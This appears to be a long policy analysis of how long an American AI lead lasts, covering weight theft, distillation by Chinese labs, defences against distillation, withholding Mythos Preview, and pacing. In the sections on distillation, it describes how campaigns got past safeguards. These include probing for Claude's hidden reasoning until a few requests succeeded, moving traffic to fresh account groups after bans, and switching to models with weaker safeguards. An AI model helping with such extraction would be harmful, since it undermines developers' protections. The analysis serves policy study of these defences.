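Hacking is the clearest case of a gain that could outlast the stolen model. If the model finds an unknown flaw in a power company's software in its first week, the intruder may still be inside the network when the model is obsolete. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen was writing about threats to China and did not say that anybody had used either model against it. The gain is smaller if defenders have had the same model for months and have fixed the flaws it can find, so the most dangerous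 model to lose would be one that the leader has not yet shared with them.

Breaking codes could do lasting damage too. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. It also says that adversaries already store encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Faisal points out that an adversary could steal the discoveries. The weights would not contain them ready-made, but a thief might get the model to find them again. Switching to newer encryption would protect later messages but not those the adversary had already stored.

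A stolen model could also speed up the thief's own research, and what the researchers learn stays with them. If the stolen model makes research $m_s$ times as fast as it would be without AI, and the thief's own model makes it $m_f$ times as fast, then using the stolen one for $T$ months gains

$$T\left(\frac{m_s}{m_f} - 1\right) \text{ months.}$$

Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). If the stolen model made research 1.8 times as fast and the thief's own model made it 1.3 times as fast, using the stolen model for six months would gain the thief a little over two months. Banerjee imagines a future model that makes research five times as fast. If the thief's own model made research 1.5 times as fast, using the stolen future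 model for six months would gain the thief fourteen months, and the thief could overtake the leader.

The first of these cases is closer to the present, and even two months may be too high an estimate. The formula ignores the shortage of chips, and every chip that runs the stolen model is one the thief cannot use for experiments. The follower's own model may also be nearly as good for the work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips. In Moonshot's 24-hour test of that skill, K3 was competitive with Fable 5, so stealing Fable 5 would have gained Moonshot very little for that job.

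### Two leaks

The two known leaks of a leading developer's weights gave recipients much less than this. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models it shared only with researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted the weights on the 4chan message board, and Meta could not get them back. Within days a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, published software that ran a small LLaMA model on a laptop. But LLaMA was never at the frontier, and OpenAI released the far stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the leak. In July Meta released Llama 2, a better model, for free under a licence that allowed commercial use.

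In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and said an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer had leaked it. Mistral released a stronger model, Mistral Large, less than a month later. Miqu shows how far someone can get with another company's weights, because Mensch said Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2. He said the main training was done when Mistral released its first model, about ten weeks after Llama 2 came out. A thief with enough chips could presumably improve a stolen model in the same way.

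Both leaks came from people the developer had trusted with the weights, and both models were soon out of date. The leaks are therefore weak evidence of what a state would gain by secretly stealing the best model in the world.

### If nobody has stolen one

No confirmed theft of a leading lab's weights had become public by early December 2026. The latest press reports, on the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe weak defences but no theft. If no theft has happened, China's developers came within about five to eight months of the frontier without the leader's weights, and that gap is the own-route lag.

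Securing the weights would then protect the United States from losing nearly all of its months-long lead overnight, but it would not lengthen that lead. Mehta notes that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could also slow the companies' own work.

There may have been no thefts so far because nobody has thought one worthwhile, so their absence doesn't show that security is good. Banerjee points out that stolen frontier weights add little when open models are only a couple of months behind, and that stealing them risks a diplomatic crisis. If chip controls and blocks on distillation slow the legitimate ways of catching up, the gap will widen and the incentive to steal will grow.

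### If somebody has

The obvious reply is that a theft may have happened without anyone noticing, and that the measured lags already include it. It is a reasonable worry. RAND's experts said that most top-tier state attacks never become public. Faisal reports that Anthropic's August risk report put sophisticated insiders and state hackers using unknown software flaws outside what its safeguards were designed to stop. (Anthropic disputes the security reviews, saying that RAND made them without access to its internal systems.)

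But a theft can only have affected the measured lags if Chinese companies used the stolen model, and there are several reasons to doubt that they did. Z.ai missed its target for GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had made distillation harder, which would hardly have mattered if Z.ai had a stolen frontier model to learn from. K3 is not a disguised copy, since its weights are public and Moonshot has described its unusual design in detail. When the White House accused Moonshot of cheating, it cited distillation and banned American chips in Thailand, not theft. This is weaker evidence than the other two facts, because governments do keep some thefts quiet. According to McGuire, K3 often introduces itself as Claude. Learning from a stolen Claude would cause this, but so would ordinary distillation, without any break-in.

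The Chinese lag has averaged seven months since 2023, and K3's was about five. If the lag would otherwise have stayed at its average, theft could have shortened it by at most about two months, and distillation and better research could also explain those two months. Theft could have had a larger effect if chip controls were lengthening the lag at the same time, but no public evidence points to that.

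If a state kept a stolen model for its spies, the figures would not reflect it, and the state would be much closer to the frontier than outsiders knew. Better security could not recover that copy, but it could stop the next theft. Within a year at most, the stolen model would probably be no better than what the state's own companies had built.

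## How much of a lead does distillation remove?

A developer that cannot steal a model can still distill it by training on its answers. Distillation probably puts Chinese developers one to three months closer to the American frontier than they would otherwise be, although nobody has measured the effect directly. American security agencies call it the core of the Chinese firms' strategy, but some researchers who know the Chinese labs well think losing it would set the firms back only briefly.

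### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible answer, as well as from the answer the teacher picks. For example, a teacher continuing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" might give 90 percent to "Canberra", 8 percent to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "Tuesday". The student can learn from those numbers that Sydney is a natural mistake and Tuesday is not. Researchers call this extra information dark knowledge. It makes training markedly more effective than answers alone do, according to *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on defences against distillation.

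Training adjusts the student's weights to shrink the quantity

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to the next token $y$, and $q(y)$ is the student's. The sum is zero only when the two agree on every token.

A customer of a commercial model cannot do this, because the service sends back text without the probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The customer sees only the tokens that the teacher picked, so the student trains to make those tokens more likely, which means shrinking $-\log q(y)$ for each one. Averaged over many of the teacher's answers, that quantity is

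$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[-\log q(y)\big] = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

$H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the teacher is and does not depend on the student. Training on text therefore has the same target as training on probabilities, but it needs more examples. That Sydney gets 8 percent can be read directly from the probabilities, but estimating it from the teacher's answers would take dozens of them. The accusations against Chinese firms concern the text method, which almost everyone now also calls distillation.

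Hiding the teacher's reasoning hinders a distiller more than hiding its probabilities, because a student can learn how to solve problems from the reasoning. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports a small experiment on this, with Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. The student solved 68.4 percent of 500 mathematics problems before distillation and 67.8 percent after training on the full output of a larger Qwen model, so it gained nothing. After training on the larger model's answers without the working, it solved 31.4 percent, probably because it had learned to answer without working the problem out.

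The American labs therefore hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary of it. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that students still gained some ability from the summaries that commercial models give. It also tested defences that alter the teacher's text so that students learn less from it. Earlier tests of such defences had used a student that trains equally on everything it collects. When Allouah and colleagues let the student concentrate on the most useful examples, its accuracy rose by roughly half, and they consider even that a lower bound on what a determined distiller could get.

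Weight security cannot prevent distillation, because a distiller needs only the model's outputs, which the developer sells.

### What the accusers say happened

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation in February 2026, when it said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

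OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on China the same month. In testimony to that committee, Mahmood quotes OpenAI's charge that DeepSeek and others used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities. According to Lawfare, Google reported a much smaller case of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

The White House made the same accusation on 23 April in memorandum NSTM-4. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign firms release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

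In June, Anthropic wrote to senators about a distillation campaign against Claude, which it attributed to operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and its Qwen lab. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that the campaign involved 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June.

Anthropic published much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The last column below shows each total divided by the length of the period.

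| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

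These add up to 190 million exchanges, about twelve times the February figure, but the totals overstate how much text the firms obtained for teaching their own models. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of these for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build the systems on which it trains its models. Some of the benefit to the firms was therefore ordinary skilled labour.

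### Kimi K3 and the missing Fable campaign

The most prominent accusation concerns Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of training K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable 5. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the charge in a joint advisory on 8 September. Caixin Global (2026) summarises the advisory as alleging that Moonshot took "significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3 and had earlier taken data from OpenAI's GPT-4o for Kimi K2.

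Moonshot had little time to do this. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the American government had lifted its export controls on Fable, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That gave Moonshot about two weeks after access returned, plus whatever time it had before the controls began. A lab could use a few weeks of Fable's answers to polish a nearly finished model, but hardly to build one with 2.8 trillion weights.

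Anthropic's September account also fits poorly with the charge. It lists Opus, the Claude line below Fable, as Moonshot's main target. It also says that, among all the misuse Anthropic had found, only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The only attempt to distill Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, and that attempt failed. If one trusts Anthropic, there is good evidence that Moonshot learned from Claude, but not that it learned much from Fable.

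Anthropic's claims are open to question because only Anthropic can see its logs, it published its conclusions but not the logs, and it competes with the firms it accuses. The agencies' advisory is only partly independent support because, according to Caixin Global, OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for the investigation.

Better outside evidence came in November from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters concluded that Chinese organisations use the output of leading American models to train domestic rivals, in increasingly sophisticated ways. The review supports the claim that the practice is common and is independent of the American labs, though the number of exchanges with Claude still comes only from Anthropic.

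### How much computing power it saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the most careful public attempt to estimate how much of a lead distillation removes. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so the analysis examines whether distillation could make up for a tenfold gap.

Its main example is R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek used R1 as a teacher for several smaller Qwen models, with these results (in percent of questions answered correctly):

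| Model | Active weights | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (school mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Distillation greatly improved performance on school mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter student solved 92.8 percent of problems, while a closely related Qwen model in the *DistillGuard* experiment solved 68.4 percent of similar problems without help from R1. Science knowledge transferred less well, and the smaller students scored far below the teacher on science questions. Epoch AI calculates that matching the students' MATH scores without distillation would have taken orders of magnitude more compute in pre-training,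 the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Matching their GPQA scores would have taken only several times more.

Epoch AI says the student models learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes training them on 800,000 worked examples, so a lab with access only to a model's text could do much the same. R1 also makes a better teacher because it shows its full working, which the lab could not get from a closed American model.

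DeepSeek needed very little text. Its 800,000 examples, at about 5,000 tokens each, come to 4 billion tokens. That is roughly 16 gigabytes of plain text, or one percent of the size of K3's weights file. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. Lambert estimates 150 to 400 billion for MiniMax and Moonshot together. The exchanges may be shorter than 10,000 tokens, since the agencies describe billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, which suggests about a thousand tokens each. Even at that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would hold almost forty times as much text as DeepSeek used. The supply of text probably no longer limits what the Chinese labs can learn from distillation.

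A saving on two benchmarks overstates the saving on general ability, so Epoch AI looks for broader examples. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so six-fold is an upper bound on what distillation saved. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from its main ones, seem to have several times fewer weights and do only slightly worse on many tests. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but not by enough to make up for a tenfold gap.

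### From compute to months

How many months is a several-fold saving worth? That depends on how fast the frontier moves. Suppose the leaders' effective compute, meaning their chips multiplied by the efficiency of their methods, grows tenfold a year. A follower that needs $s$ times less compute for the same result is then ahead of where it would have been by

$$12 \times \frac{\log s}{\log 10} \text{ months,}$$

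which comes to 5.7 months for a threefold saving.

Applying distillation's saving to all of a lab's compute overstates its effect. Epoch AI points out that labs use most of their compute for experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more for experiments than for final training runs. If final training takes a third of a lab's compute and distillation cuts that third to a ninth, the total falls by only 22 percent, a 1.3-fold saving worth 1.3 months.

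The truth is probably between those figures. Distillation must save some experiments too, since a lab that can study good worked examples has fewer recipes to try. But the leaders also distil, and an advantage they share does not shorten their lead. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was ahead of its larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

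### Could the Chinese labs manage without it?

In their advisory, which CyberScoop also reports, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy. They said DeepSeek had relied on distillation for R1, and that its famous claim to have trained the model with very little computing power was therefore false. Just Security argues more cautiously that engineering alone does not explain China's apparent gains in efficiency.

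The distillation campaigns began in late 2024, according to the agencies, and the Chinese lag has since shrunk by perhaps two months, from an average of seven to five for K3. If distillation were the main reason Chinese labs keep up, one would expect a much larger drop. American chip controls tightened over the same period and may have hidden a larger benefit from distillation, so estimating the lag without distillation means guessing the effects of both.

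Comparing the labs with one another also suggests a small effect. By February Moonshot had held more than twenty times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek had. In April the two firms released Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 151.0 and 149.2 on the ECI. The frontier usually advances that much in about a month and a half, and the difference is within the margin of error. MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot but released none of the models that were China's best this year. This comparison is crude because it counts only the Claude traffic that Anthropic noticed, and DeepSeek may have learned more from OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleges. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that access to the best model to distill from determines which labs do well.

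Lambert thinks distillation is useful but not crucial, mainly because of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The student has to produce these attempts itself, which takes most of the compute. A teacher's worked examples give it a better start but don't replace this work. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model can learn to reason this way without worked examples, though its output was harder to read.

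This argument is incomplete because a teacher can help with reinforcement learning without supplying the attempts, by setting the problems and grading the answers. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, and in September it said that Zhipu had done the same and had also used Claude to write training tasks. Lambert doubted that DeepSeek's effort was more than an experiment. That was reasonable at 150,000 exchanges, but such doubt is less reasonable at the volumes Anthropic reported in September.

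Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and visited most of the leading Chinese labs this year, argues that independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they are short of data. American labs buy worked problems from firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay engineers and consultants to write and grade them. China has no similar industry, and one team told Xu's group that it had tried Chinese suppliers but the quality was too poor to be worth the money. Xu argues that labs inside large technology companies need distillation much less because they can use their parent companies' data.

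Anthropic's later findings contradict the second half of that. By its count, the heaviest distiller is Alibaba, which has one of the largest stores of commercial data in China, and Xiaomi is also on the list. Xu's conclusion may still hold, because hiring experts to write problems is far easier than building the machines that make advanced chips, so a lab that lost access to Claude could eventually buy a substitute. Xu expects a "temporary setback" but doesn't estimate how long it would last, which is the important point for the length of a lead.

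Both sides of the distillation debate have cited Kimi K3. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 had just topped an Arena coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5, its supposed teacher. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, since Sonnet also once passed Opus, its own supposed teacher, on a leaderboard.

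The Decoder offers a different reading, based on K3's weak hacking scores. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about attacks, so a model distilled from Claude would have seen few examples of them and would end up strong in general but weak at hacking. This is plausible, but Anthropic says its own research found that distilled models can gain dangerous abilities in hacking and biology even from exchanges that hardly mention those subjects. Chinese models also tend to be weakest on long, multi-step tasks of every kind, so K3's scores need no special explanation.

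By the compute arithmetic, distillation could remove anywhere from one to six months of a lead. The history of the lag and the comparison between labs both favour the lower part of that range, so the estimate is one to three months. If distillation removes two months, K3 would have lagged by about seven months without it, rather than about five. Weight security would then have protected two more months of lead in the absence of distillation, because stealing the weights would have saved a lab more time.

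### What the defences have achieved

Anthropic runs programs that look for signs of distillation, such as thousands of near-identical requests aimed at one skill. It tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts, then bans all the accounts together. It can also require suspicious customers to prove their identity, and it shares its findings with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and Fable 5.1 added further protection for the reasoning in long conversations.

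Defences against distillation have had mixed results so far. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. In another case, a lab tested more than twelve thousand requests for Claude's hidden reasoning. The defences stopped the vast majority, but a few succeeded, and the lab based a larger campaign on those.

Zhipu's attempt on Fable is the best evidence that defences can work. Before it released GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skill but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. GLM-5.3 still came out in the same class as Mythos Preview, by Anthropic's own account, so protecting Fable slowed Zhipu little, if at all. A single lab's defences can't do much while a competitor's model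 of similar strength is easier to copy.

Researchers are also trying to make a model's answers less useful for training other models while keeping them useful to customers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) does this by altering the style of the teacher's text. Student models trained on the altered text did worse at school mathematics, and running the text through an older paraphrasing program first did not fix this. Results like this are best treated as provisional, given what Allouah and colleagues found about students that adapt.

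The government has mostly offered information. In NSTM-4, it promised to share intelligence with companies and to "explore" ways to hold foreign firms to account, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June directed agencies to form partnerships with the labs. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. A Chinese specialist quoted by Caixin Global says that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines the practice, which is why the American firms went to Congress instead of court.

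Anthropic asked the senators for penalties, which could hurt Alibaba because its shares trade in New York. But sanctions would disrupt other trade between the US and China. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that the Commerce Department had prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its trade blacklist in June, but that the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Uren also doubts that policing would achieve much, because the grey market that sells American AI in China has many customers besides the labs, such as students and programmers, and would continue without the distillers.

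Part of the American industry also opposes broad limits. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. They argued that distillation is an ordinary technique and that the law should target only unlawful extraction. All of them stand to lose from wider restrictions. Nvidia sells chips to the people who train and run open models, and in August Meta released a model whose training relied on distillation.

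There are signs that Chinese labs have found it harder to keep up since the summer. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of American safeguards against distillation. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) says the labs could lag by up to nine months, and blames export controls as well as the crackdown on distillation.

Neither of these shows how much of the delay comes from distillation. The rule on Chinese firms' use of American chips abroad took effect in the same month, and Fable 5.2 had just pushed the frontier forward faster than usual. It is also too early to see most of the effect. Text that a lab collected between May and July would go into its autumn models, so a shortage that began in late summer should show up mainly in models released this winter. If those models arrive late from firms that still have enough chips,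 the defences will have caused some of the delay.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, single out distillation from everything else China gets from the United States, because it plausibly matters a lot and is comparatively fixable. The only complete fix so far was an accident. While the export controls on Fable were in force, Uren writes, they probably did prevent Chinese firms from distilling it, but only because they stopped practically everybody else from using it too.

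## Does a lead last longer if the leader withholds its model or slows down?

A developer can keep followers from distilling its best model by restricting access to it, because they can't distil a model they can't query. Combined with secure weights, this closes two of a follower's routes to catching up. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it seems to have gained very little time, mainly because a competitor soon released a model about as capable. Slowing down is riskier, and its effect on the lead depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader, which nobody has measured.

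### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to a small group of partners, through Project Glasswing. Its stated reason, quoted by Willison (2026), was that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Epoch AI later analysed about fifteen hacking benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building working attacks. The model was also much better at other tasks, including mathematics. WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models, reports that it scored 97.6 percent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, against 42.3 percent for Opus 4.6, a model two months older.

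About 50 organisations had access at first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and each had to meet the company's security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic has also restricted access to the successors, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Two hundred known customers are much easier to watch than the general public, but outsiders can still get access through them. An unauthorised group reportedly used Mythos Preview in April through a contractor's access. DeepSeek trained its small Qwen models on about 4 billion tokens, which would cost $200,000 at the price of Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic gave its partners $100 million in free usage, and a spy inside one partner might be able to hide 4 billion tokens of traffic among the scans of a large codebase.

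### When others matched it

| Date in 2026 | Event | Months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | Anthropic's staff start using a version of Mythos Preview | −1.5 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores above 162 on the ECI | 0.5 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public | 2.1 |
| 30 September | Anthropic puts the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, in the same class | 5.8 |
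| 23 October | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 162 on the ECI | 6.5 |

A Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, had probably matched Mythos Preview in general capability by early November, though some commentators were still saying that none had after almost seven months. scaling01 had estimated Mythos Preview's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at 161. Epoch AI gave K3.1 Pro 162, as the commenter StanislavKrym reported in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026). The one-point difference is well within the margin of error, so the two models look about equal. K3.1 Pro also arrived well before March 2027, when scaling01 had expected a Chinese model to reach that level.

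The least reliable figure in this comparison is Mythos Preview's score of 161. Anthropic calculates an ECI for its own models mostly from private benchmarks, and according to *Epoch AI*, a wiki entry about the organisation, the results are not directly comparable with the public index. If Mythos Preview's true score were 165, K3.1 Pro would still be behind it.

The commentators may have been right about hacking. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing its weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so its scores cannot show how capable a hacking model Moonshot could have built. GLM-5.3 is the better candidate, though Anthropic, which claimed it was in the same class, is a competitor, and GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome in Epoch AI's experiment.

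Even if GLM-5.3 only came close to Mythos-class performance, it did so without learning from a Mythos model, because Zhipu's attempt to distil Fable had failed. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and one Chinese company, by its own account, got there in four months.

### What withholding gained

K3.1 Pro allows a rough comparison between a withheld model, Mythos Preview, and one on sale, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reached Mythos Preview's level six and a half months after that model was announced. It reached the level of GPT-5.5 Pro, which anyone could buy and try to distil, exactly six months after that model's release. The two-week difference is just the time between the two American launches. By late April Chinese developers had a model of about the same general ability to learn from, so Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview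 could not have held them back much.

Withholding did hide part of the existing lead. In April, Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than the two-month-old Opus 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post, therefore put the gap at under two months without Mythos and about six months with it, since Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since February. China could also be further along than its public models show. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China, too, runs models it has not made public.

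Mythos Preview is a poor test of withholding for other reasons too. It was a bigger jump than usual. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 158.6 a month earlier, so the frontier was moving at about twice its normal speed, and a follower would need longer to catch up whether or not it could distil the model. Chinese developers are also short of compute, and six months may just be how long they need to train a model of this size on the chips they have.

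The third is that Claude models are better at coding than their overall ECI would suggest, as Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found. A Chinese model could therefore match Mythos Preview's ECI and still be well behind it at coding, which is probably what a rival would most want to copy. Other indexes would also give different answers. K3.1 Pro was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), but it is seven points behind Astra on the ECI.

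### What withholding costs

Project Glasswing cost Anthropic $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, WaveSpeedAI reports. Anthropic also gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the withheld model during the nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 Pro during that time. A lab that is alone in withholding its model therefore loses customers to its competitors and cannot stop followers from learning from those competitors' models.

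Withholding a model also keeps it from many defenders. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will need tools this strong, and it had given access to about 200. It said it wanted to release them more widely, but that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had good enough safeguards.

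Anthropic later compromised by selling the model and withholding only the dangerous skills. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a personal wiki, Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable passes risky requests about hacking and biology to weaker Opus models, while Mythos answers them for approved users. This makes Fable's weights more important to protect, because anyone who stole them would also have Mythos.

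### If followers depend on the leader

A leader can withhold its model from followers while it continues its research. It could also slow the research, which is usually called pacing. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that labs use for it, while continuing to put AI to use. Supporters of pacing want more time for safety research. Critics usually object that China would overtake the United States.

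*America First*, an essay in the newsletter mtslive, points out that this objection is hard to reconcile with another common belief, that Chinese models improve by borrowing from American ones. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, American labs could slow everyone down by slowing themselves, without a treaty.

The two possibilities are easy to write down. Let $S(t)$ be the capability of the best American model that the follower can learn from at time $t$, and let $F(t)$ be the follower's own capability. If the follower's progress is completely tied to the leader's, it repeats what the leader did $L$ months earlier:

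$$F(t) = S(t - L)$$

If its progress is completely home-grown, it advances at its own speed $r$ whatever the leader does:

$$F(t) = F(0) + rt$$

Suppose the lag is six months, as it was for K3.1 Pro, and both sides normally advance at the same speed. The table measures leads in months of progress at that speed.

| What the leader does | Tied follower | Home-grown follower |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for 3 months | The lead falls to 3 months, then recovers to 6 | The lead falls to 3 months and stays there |
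| Stops for 12 months | The follower draws level after 6 months and gets stuck; the lead recovers to 6 after the leader restarts | The follower draws level after 6 months and finishes 6 months ahead |
| Works at half speed for 12 months | The follower is still 6 calendar months behind, but the gap in capability is half as big | The follower draws level |
| Works at full speed but withholds its new models for 12 months | The lead grows to 12 months | The lead stays at 6 months |

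A leader that slows down keeps its lead in months, but not in points, over a follower whose progress depends on the leader's. If the follower develops its models independently, a complete stop shortens the lead by one month for every month the stop lasts.

The true figure is probably between those in the two columns. If the leader stopped for twelve months and a follower with nothing left to copy continued at 60 percent of its usual speed, the follower would end up 3.6 months ahead.

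The last row matters most for weight security. *America First* notes that labs could slow the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal research nearly as much. If every American lab did that and Chinese progress were tied to American releases, the lead would grow while they kept it up, but a single theft could wipe it out. Secure weights would then protect a lead of up to twelve months instead of six. Nobody has tried this, and after Mythos Preview it is hard to imagine all the American labs withholding new models for a year unless a law required it.

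### Where Chinese capability comes from

tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down, and divide Chinese capability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The part they call US-derived comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments that Chinese firms buy, espionage, staff returning from America, and the help that Chinese researchers get from using American models.

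A follower can get capabilities from the United States that don't depend on how fast the United States is moving now. Smuggled chips and researchers who have already returned home from California would be just as useful during a US pause. But distillation and the theft of new ideas would stop helping once the follower had taken everything the leader had. A follower could therefore owe most of its ability to the United States and still keep advancing if the United States stopped.

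Scores on Epoch AI's index give some support to the view that a follower's pace is tied to the leader's. The American frontier sped up after OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, but Chinese developers kept up. DeepSeek's R1 passed one of those first models, o1-mini, within about four months. From R1's 139 in January 2025 to K3.1 Pro's 162 in October 2026, the best Chinese scores rose by about 13 points a year, nearly as fast as the American ones. A follower working entirely alone would have been unlikely to speed up at the same time.

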